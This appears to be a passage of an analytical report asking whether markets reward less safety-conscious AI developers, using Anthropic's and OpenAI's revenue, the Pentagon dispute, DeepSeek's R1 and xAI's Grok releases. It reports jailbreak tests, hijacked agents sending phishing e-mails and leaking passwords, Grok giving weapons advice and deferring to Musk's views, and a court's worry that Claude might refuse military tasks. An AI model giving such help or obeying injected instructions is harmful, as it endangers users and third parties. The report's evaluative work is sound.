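| Run rate, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
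| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In the third quarter, OpenAI's sales grew by nearly 50 percent and Anthropic's by 47 percent, but Anthropic added more in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with about $3.3 billion for OpenAI.

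Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Those up to June come from the prospectus for its initial public offering, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. OpenAI is still private, and its third-quarter revenue figure comes from an unnamed person who knew what it had told investors on 10 November. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

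Friar said publicly that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*). Reuters couldn't confirm the November figure, but it had its own source for $50 billion in September (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

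Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* explains that most of that loss reflects a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into Anthropic shares. The company's operating loss for the same six months was $693 million.

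### How accounting affects the comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of what the customer pays. Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue, while counting only the developer's share gives $70.

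The difference makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is, but Anthropic is probably still ahead. A change of method would have to remove $7 billion, or 41 percent, of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to erase the lead. If cloud companies made half of its sales and kept 30 percent of the price, removing their share would cut revenue by 15 percent, to $14.4 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion. The two companies would be about level if cloud companies made 60 percent of the sales and kept 70 percent of the price.

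Investors have also come to value Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share in November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, after the company lowered its target.

### Consumers and businesses

OpenAI still has far more users than Anthropic. It told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for the service, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott says in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude has a solid base of business users but is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

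Most of ChatGPT's users bring in little money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company already gets most of its revenue from businesses. If that was true in the third quarter, revenue from all other sources was less than $5 billion, or at most a little over $4 per weekly user. Advertising may raise that figure. OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and they recently reached a run rate of $3 billion.

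Anthropic trained its early models for coding, which helped it attract businesses that pay by usage. It says that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 with it in the year to September. This is Anthropic's own count, published while it was selling shares. The count doesn't measure Anthropic's share of the business market, because a company can spend that much with Anthropic and more with OpenAI.

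The *Wall Street Journal* attributes Anthropic's rise past OpenAI partly to Anthropic's coding tool, and OpenAI's flat sales after September largely to the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Both explanations concern how useful the products are, and would hold even if customers didn't care which company is more careful.

### What Anthropic's growth says about the claim

Anthropic has the highest safety grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and, on the best available figures, the highest revenue of any company whose main business is AI models. Its growth in 2026 is strong evidence against the broad claim that customers consistently move towards the least careful developer.

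Anthropic made up for its late start among businesses, which can compare models on their own tasks and switch suppliers when a better one appears. It hasn't caught up among consumers, who mostly pay nothing and have less reason to compare. OpenAI has kept its consumer lead through several changes in who has the best model. Any harm from the 2022 delay would have been in the consumer market, so Anthropic's recovery among businesses doesn't show that holding back did no harm.

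More recent restraint has had no visible effect on sales. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, while the company was restricting access to Mythos. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos had been on general sale. But if withholding the best model regularly drove business customers away, growth should have slowed that quarter, and it didn't slow until the next one.

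Anthropic's leaders have argued both sides. Amodei compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the market rewards companies that take risks. Jack Clark, another co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". The revenue figures fit Clark's view better now than when he said this, but they can't confirm it, because a careful company may succeed for other reasons, such as being good at making coding tools.

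### The Pentagon dispute

Limits on what customers may do with a model can reduce sales more directly than a delay. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in February 2026 after refusing the department's demand for unrestricted use of its models, according to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026).

Anthropic had already accepted most military work when it lost the contract over a few narrow limits. It ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not helping people choose military targets. The US government reportedly used its technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

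After the government changed suppliers, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two separate laws (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). This allowed the government to stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached different results.

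| | District court, California | Court of Appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, two votes to one |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage by an "adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Reason the court saw for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

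Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Judge Rita Lin in California found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Her order still leaves the Pentagon free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The appeals court in Washington applied a law whose broader definition of risk does not require bad intent. It accepted the government's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority also concluded that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to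 the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

By this reasoning, a model's tendency to refuse is a defect in the product, so any developer that trains a model to turn down certain requests could face the same objection from a military buyer.

Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors using Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic wins. Some had already been asked to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products.

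Anthropic's caution clearly lost it the contract, which it could have kept by dropping its limits. How much of the damage from the wider ban was also due to caution depends partly on which court was right. Lin found that the ban punished the company for criticising the government in public, which would make the damage mostly a result of speaking out. The Washington court found that the ban followed from the refused contract term, which would make it a result of the limits themselves.

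The contract was small compared with the rest of Anthropic's business. The Pentagon had announced it in July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, about 1.2 percent of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The ban could cost more if contractors also stop using Claude for unrelated work. The prospectus lists the conflict with the Trump administration among the risks to investors, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). But Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the quarter after the designation, so any such losses were small compared with what it gained elsewhere.

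OpenAI was the first rival to benefit. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, it announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts with the same $200 million ceiling. The dispute fits the prediction that a customer who wants fewer limits will go to another supplier, although OpenAI had the second-highest safety grade.

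## DeepSeek: a strong model with little safety documentation

Anthropic's sales grew while it was holding products back, so supporters of the claim need examples of developers that rank low on safety. The best known is DeepSeek, an offshoot of a Chinese hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, and DeepSeek published almost nothing about its safety.

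### What DeepSeek published in January 2025

DeepSeek let anyone download R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use. It also released R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model, and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explained the training method and compared R1 with rivals on benchmarks. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2 percent.

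DeepSeek released R1 without a system card or any results from safety tests. OpenAI had published a system card for o1 the month before. DeepSeek also had no safety framework and did not disclose what R1 cost to train.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text using 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include these answers on purpose.

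To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave V3-Base problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer received a reward r that was higher if it was correct. The training method then scored every answer against its own group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Nobody has to write worked solutions. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent with this training, which never rewarded safety.

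R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then repeated the training on checkable problems, added about 800,000 more examples, and finished with training that also covered ordinary requests.

DeepSeek used a separate reward for safety in that last round. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September, describes a model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. This model scored R1's answers to 12,000 questions about harmful subjects. DeepSeek used the safety and helpfulness rewards in only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could teach a model to exploit flaws in such rewards.

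DeepSeek gave R1 some safety training, and the training round that included it did not visibly harm R1's reasoning. During that round, R1's AIME score rose from 78.1 to 79.8 percent, and its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1746 to 2029. The round also included training on mathematics and code, so these gains don't show the effect of the safety training alone.

### What the $5.6 million covers

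The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of about $6 million for V3, the model DeepSeek released in December 2024. People often quote this figure as the cost of R1. The network equipment company Cisco, for example, called it "a mere fraction of the billions spent by companies like OpenAI". DeepSeek disclosed the additional cost of R1 only in the later version of the R1 paper.

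| | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: instruction and safety training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: preparing examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These are estimates of what it would have cost to rent the chips for the final training runs. They leave out salaries, failed experiments and data collection. The billions OpenAI spends cover all of that, as well as running ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people. The $294,000 for R1 also excludes the cost of training V3-Base, the model it was built on.

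The reported chip hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published design and predicted 2.5 million hours, compared with DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million hours on better chips, about 11 times as many, for similar or worse results. Most of that gap comes from V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, also about 11 times as many.

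Skipping safety work can't explain much of DeepSeek's low computing cost. R1's own training took 1.4 percent of the total hours, so DeepSeek could have repeated all of it for safety and still spent less than $6 million. Anthropic put 6 percent of its research computing into safety in one week of 2026, and the same share at DeepSeek would have cost less than $400,000. Safety tests cost even less. Cisco spent under $50 on the one described below.

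The time saved is harder to judge. Training R1-Zero and R1 took about 280 hours in total, or less than twelve days, so even a few weeks of testing would have taken longer than training.

### The Cisco and CAISI tests

Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested its safeguards. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful tasks in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. Software and human reviewers found that R1 complied with all 50. Fortune (2025) reported that the model's answers included recipes for chemical mixtures and instructions for cybercrime.

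SecurityWeek reported a success rate of 26 percent against OpenAI's o1 and between 36 and 96 percent against the other models tested. R1 therefore did worst, but not by a clear margin. A rate of 96 percent is 48 of the 50 requests, two fewer than for R1, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Readers commenting on Cisco's post pointed out that Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o had done little better.

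Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards. Its test can't show that, because a model that never had strong safeguards would have failed in the same way. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to publicize such failures.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528 (an update of R1), complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

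CAISI also tested agent hijacking by giving agents a legitimate task in a simulated environment and exposing them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from it. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. Some hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware or passed on users' passwords. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, because it could describe rates of 12 and 1 percent or of 96 and 8 percent.

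The DeepSeek models also trailed American models in capability. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best at the time. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 percent less to use on average.

The announcement was openly political, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, and the best confirmation on jailbreaks comes from DeepSeek.

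### The safety report in the Nature version

The *Nature* paper of 17 September 2025 contains a statement on ethics and safety, and its supplement contains a detailed safety report, which also appears in the revised edition of *DeepSeek-R1*. The report can't have been part of the January release, because it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February, and benchmark results that DeepSeek collected in April.

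DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects such as discrimination, crime and self-harm. It gave them to each model directly, then again with jailbreaks drawn from a set of 2,232 templates. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to classify each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and in a sample these labels matched human ones more than 95 percent of the time.

| | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
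|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The filter in the bottom row runs on DeepSeek's own service. If a user's message contains sensitive words, V3 checks the conversation, and the filter withdraws the answer if V3 rates it unsafe. With the filter, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than o1 did. But the filter doesn't come with the downloadable version of R1, and DeepSeek recommends that people who use that version build their own.

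Guo and colleagues rate the safety of R1 without the filter as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. The table supports this for direct questions, where the two models are about three points apart, but not for jailbreaks, which got an unsafe answer from R1 almost three times as often as from GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use.

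V3 offers a fairer comparison with R1, since DeepSeek built both from V3-Base and tested both without the filter. Jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 36 percent of the time from V3 and 86 percent of the time from R1. Something in the way DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 left R1 with weaker safeguards than V3, which supports Cisco's suggestion more than Cisco's own test did. The reasoning training may have weakened the safeguards, or DeepSeek may have put less effort into building them.

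DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, the collection from which Cisco had drawn its 50 requests. Without the filter, R1 scored only 35 percent for safety even though DeepSeek used no jailbreaks, so many of Cisco's requests may have needed little or no jailbreaking. DeepSeek attributes the low score largely to copyright violations, such as R1's willingness to write out song lyrics. Some of the unsafe material was also in R1's visible reasoning rather than its final answers, and the score rose to 58 percent when DeepSeek hid the reasoning.

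The report improves on what DeepSeek published in January, and it is more candid than a company protecting its reputation might have been. It still leaves out much of what the leading American developers test. It covers whether R1 answers harmful questions, but not how much those answers would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. DeepSeek acknowledges that better reasoning can make R1's dangerous instructions more workable, but it published the report eight months after releasing the weights, when it could no longer withdraw them.

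### What accompanied V4 in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with another technical report. The evaluation appendices of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compare V4 Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on Chinese business and creative writing, and with DeepSeek's own V3.2 on answering questions using web search. In the acknowledgements, DeepSeek thanks its testers for feedback on the models' capabilities.

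Outside assessments suggest that safety hadn't become a higher priority. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek its F after V4 came out. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but its safeguards failed almost completely against adversarial prompts. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro for capability and cost but published no safety results for it.

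### Downloads, share prices and bans

After DeepSeek released R1, its app soon reached the top of Apple's download chart, and the share price of the chip maker Nvidia fell by 17 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) puts the loss across American technology shares at $1 trillion.

Investors seem to have feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips than expected, and the misread training cost probably added to that fear. The fall in share prices shows how much R1 surprised people, but it brought DeepSeek no revenue and does not measure the company's market position.

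Several governments restricted DeepSeek's app. Italy's data protection authority blocked it at the end of January 2025. Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use within days, and South Korea suspended new downloads from February to April. The governments were mainly concerned about how DeepSeek handled personal data and whether the Chinese state could access it. Better jailbreak resistance or a system card would not have settled those concerns, so the restrictions are weak evidence that neglecting model safety hurt DeepSeek.

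The bans didn't stop people from using the models. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, though from a low base. Some users may even have preferred a model that refused less, as the market version of the claim would predict. Several people who commented on Cisco's post saw R1's lack of refusals as an advantage, but a handful of comments can't show how common that view was.

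By November 2026, Gul counted DeepSeek among dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. Xiaomi released its first models in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of all use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached the top three there within weeks of its first release. However, Gul describes the frontier itself as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

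Epoch AI's index, used above to rank the developers, shows how far DeepSeek has been from the frontier since R1.

| Date | DeepSeek's best model | Best model from any developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 |
| End of 2025 | 146.5 | 155.1 | 8.6 |
| 17 July 2026 | 149.2 | 162.5 | 13.3 |
| 13 August 2026 | about 155 | 162.5 | about 7 |

R1 was between two and three months behind the frontier, based on the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The gap grew to almost a year by July 2026, then fell to about six months when DeepSeek released a better model.

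### Two readings of DeepSeek's record

R1 is evidence that a developer can get close to the frontier with little safety work. It had weak safeguards and no published safety tests, yet it was only 3 points off the record. DeepSeek may have done more safety work than this suggests, because it labeled 106,000 examples for safety training, and Chinese rules require security assessments that companies don't have to publish. R1 also came four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and showed that training a model to reason at length could work, and getting close to the frontier with a method already shown to work is easier than getting there first.

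DeepSeek's later performance can also be read as evidence against the claim. If neglecting safety gave a developer a lasting advantage, DeepSeek should have stayed close or pulled ahead. Instead its gap more than quadrupled in eighteen months, and it never held the record. But a chip shortage could have delayed DeepSeek by more than the time it saved on safety. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was export bans on advanced chips, not money. The recovery in August 2026 is also a reason not to read too much into the gap on any one date.

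Both readings compare DeepSeek with other companies, so neither can show how a more cautious DeepSeek would have done. But part of the answer can be estimated. The training costs show that the extra computing would have been cheap. A two-month delay would not have left R1 further behind the record holder, because o1 held the record until late March 2025. DeepSeek might have lost more in publicity, because Anthropic would have released Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and R1 would have looked less remarkable.

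Stricter safeguards could also have put off some users. When DeepSeek applied its filter to its own test questions, without jailbreaks, the share that R1 refused rose from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. DeepSeek has not published how many people work on safety, so the staff time needed is unknown. A serious testing programme might have occupied a few specialists or taken researchers away from the next model.

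## xAI: releases without system cards, and what followed

A shortage of chips may explain why DeepSeek fell behind. Elon Musk's xAI had plenty of chips and money, and it also released strong models with little safety documentation. The Future of Life Institute gave both companies an F in July 2026. If cutting back on safety gives a developer a lasting advantage, that advantage should be easier to see at xAI, where a lack of resources is less likely to hide it.

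### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI released the first Grok in November 2023. Axios describes it as a jokier alternative to ChatGPT with fewer restraints on its behaviour. Grok 3 followed in February 2025 without any published safety tests. An early version took first place on Arena, the leaderboard based on public votes, but the model never held the record on Epoch AI's capability index.

Grok 4 came closer to the lead. xAI released it on 9 July 2025 and claimed top benchmark scores, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). The model solved 15.9 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a record at the time, and nearly matched the leader on Epoch AI's index. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that in ordinary use, some users found it made simple coding mistakes more often than Claude or Gemini, while others thought it had different strengths. Hackers also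 got it to explain how to make bombs.

xAI published no system card with Grok 4. Only days earlier, an older version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", for which xAI apologised. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes two similar faults in the new model. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the incident and gave the name "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop both. Testers could hardly have caught the surname problem, since the meme was so new, but a few political questions before release might have revealed the searches for Musk's views.

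### Criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic researchers

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He objected to the missing system card and said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*). Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems with their safety reporting, but said they at least did some testing before release and documented it.

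Both men work for xAI's rivals, as Barak pointed out, and those rivals benefit if customers come to expect safety reports. But anyone could check that the card was missing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, xAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for transparency about how developers assess risks.

It was less clear whether xAI had tested Grok 4 at all. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tried the model and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". They could both be right, because a company can test whether its model is able to provide information about weapons without doing much to prevent it from doing so.

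### The August 2025 model card

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch. The company called the model's expert-level knowledge of biology its greatest concern. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, Grok 4 scored 60 percent through xAI's service for developers and 71 percent on the web. Human experts score 22 percent. xAI ran these tests with its safeguards removed, and it reported that filters on all its products blocked help with biological and chemical weapons. For six weeks, then, people had been using the model without any official account of a danger that xAI itself took seriously.

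With its safeguards on, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, even when xAI added jailbreaks. xAI tested a later version than the one it launched in July, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Barak. It credited the result partly to "additional safeguards", including instructions telling the model what to refuse. It did not report when it added them or how the July version would have scored. If it added them after the launch, it delayed some of the safety work as well as the documentation.

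Releasing the model before the card did help xAI. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4, with a score 3.1 points higher on Epoch AI's index. If xAI had waited for the card on 20 August, Grok 4 would have appeared almost two weeks after GPT-5 and clearly behind it. By not waiting, xAI got about a month near the top, which supports the counterfactual version of the claim on a small scale. But xAI could also have kept that month by writing the card before the launch, if the testing was already done.

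### Safety documents for later models

xAI published a card for each of its next main models, but some were late again. The table uses the dates printed on the cards.

| Model | Release | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None at launch |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, six weeks later |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Same day |
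| Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026, to developers | 7 April, four weeks later |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July, six days later |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Same day, revised 17 August |

AI CERTs' *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* (2026) gives the March date for Grok 4.20. Some users were already using the model by 17 February, so for them the delay was closer to seven weeks.

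New laws probably account for part of the improvement. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which covers malicious use and loss of control over AI, is dated 31 December 2025, the day before California's law on frontier AI took effect. According to Longterm Wiki, xAI published it to comply with that law. xAI also published a summary of Grok 4.6's training data for the European market on the day it released the model.

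xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was more informative than the Grok 4 card in some respects. xAI gave outside testers an early version to check what it refused and whether it deceived people, and the company compared the model's honesty and willingness to help with misuse with those of earlier Groks. It did not print Grok 4's results beside the new ones for harmful tasks and hijacking, but the two cards together allow the comparison.

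| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Successful hijacking attempts (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |
| Dishonest answers under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |

Grok 4.20 scored better on honesty than Grok 4 but did worse on both agent tests. Some of the difference may come from the set-up, because xAI gave Grok 4 protective instructions for the hijacking test and did not make clear whether Grok 4.20 had them too. xAI also changed the honesty test. The company openly acknowledged that when a developer's standing instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated 32 percent of the time, twice as often as Grok 4. It attributed this weakness to the model's improved ability to follow instructions.

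The cards for the 2026 models devote more space to capabilities. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published under the name xAI adopted after its merger with SpaceX, says its main purpose is to show where the model is most useful. It reports that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73 percent of forbidden requests under jailbreak attacks. The company ran these tests itself, and the jailbreak collection is not public. SpaceXAI corrected the hacking, self-harm and honesty results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after publishing it.

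### How far Grok fell behind

Less than six months after Grok 4's launch, xAI was well behind on Epoch AI's index.

| Date | xAI's best model | Best model from any developer | Gap | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, at Grok 4's launch | 146.9 | 147.5 | 0.6 | Two weeks |
| End of 2025 | 146.9 | 155.1 | 8.2 | Seven months |
| 17 July 2026, after Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 162.5 | 8.6 | Seven months |

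The last column assumes the frontier advances at its usual pace of 14 points a year. At the end of 2025, xAI was still fourth among the eight graded developers with available scores, behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The models xAI released that autumn did not raise its best score. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a cheaper, faster model that performed near Grok 4's level, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes an update with more natural conversation. The following spring, the company presented Grok 4.20 as state of the art but conceded that it did not exceed the existing frontier in hacking.

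In November 2025, Musk said Grok 5 would arrive in the first quarter of 2026 and be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin on every measure. The model missed that date. In June 2026, Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* reported that xAI had delayed Grok 5 several times and that Grok 4 was now behind models from more than ten competitors, including several Chinese companies.

Omni evaluated a model that was almost a year old, and xAI had since released several updates. But the updates were also weak, at least in office work. Artificial Analysis runs a test that compares documents and other professional work in pairs. Grok 4.3 had a rating of 1085 on this test, while GLM-5.2 from Z.ai had 1514. On the usual rating scale, GLM-5.2 should win about 92 percent of comparisons between the two.

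### The partial recovery with Grok 4.5 and 4.6

Grok 4.5 raised xAI's rating on the office-work test from 1085 to 1539, ahead of GPT-5.5. Musk called it an "Opus-class model" that was faster and cheaper, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In SpaceXAI's own results, Grok 4.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on eight of 12 coding and office tests. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, beat Grok 4.5 on six of nine.

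Grok 4.5 lost one of its benchmark wins in a later test. In July, xAI reported that the model had beaten every rival xAI tested on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks. Grok 4.5 scored 29 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 26 and Fable 5 scored 24. In August, the evaluation company Abundant AI tested the models on a revised version of the benchmark. Grok 4.5 again scored 29 percent, but Opus 4.8 scored 49 and Fable 5 scored 45. The July ranking therefore depended heavily on the version of the test or on how xAI ran the rival models.

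Grok 4.6 narrowed the gap with the leaders in some kinds of work. On the same office test, it came second to Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 beat it on eight of the 11 coding and office tests in SpaceXAI's card. One of Grok 4.6's three wins was on CursorBench, which is run by the coding software company Cursor. Cursor had supplied training data for the model, and SpaceX bought the company that same month, so the result was not independent. The AI start-up Cognition, which had weaker ties to xAI, ran its own coding test and ranked Grok 4.6 just above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly below Opus 5 and Fable 5.

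At the start of September, Musk promised Grok 4.7 within ten days, with 2.1 trillion parameters and better results in every respect than Grok 4.6 (The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*). But in late October, KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* still described SpaceX's own AI software as overshadowed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 clearly improved on the models xAI had released that spring, but neither regained Grok 4's near-tie for the lead.

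### Funding, the merger and SpaceX's AI revenue

Investors kept funding xAI while Grok fell behind. xAI raised $20 billion on 6 January 2026, according to *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI’s truth-first bet* (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Musk ran both companies, so the price is weaker evidence of xAI's value than a price negotiated between independent companies.

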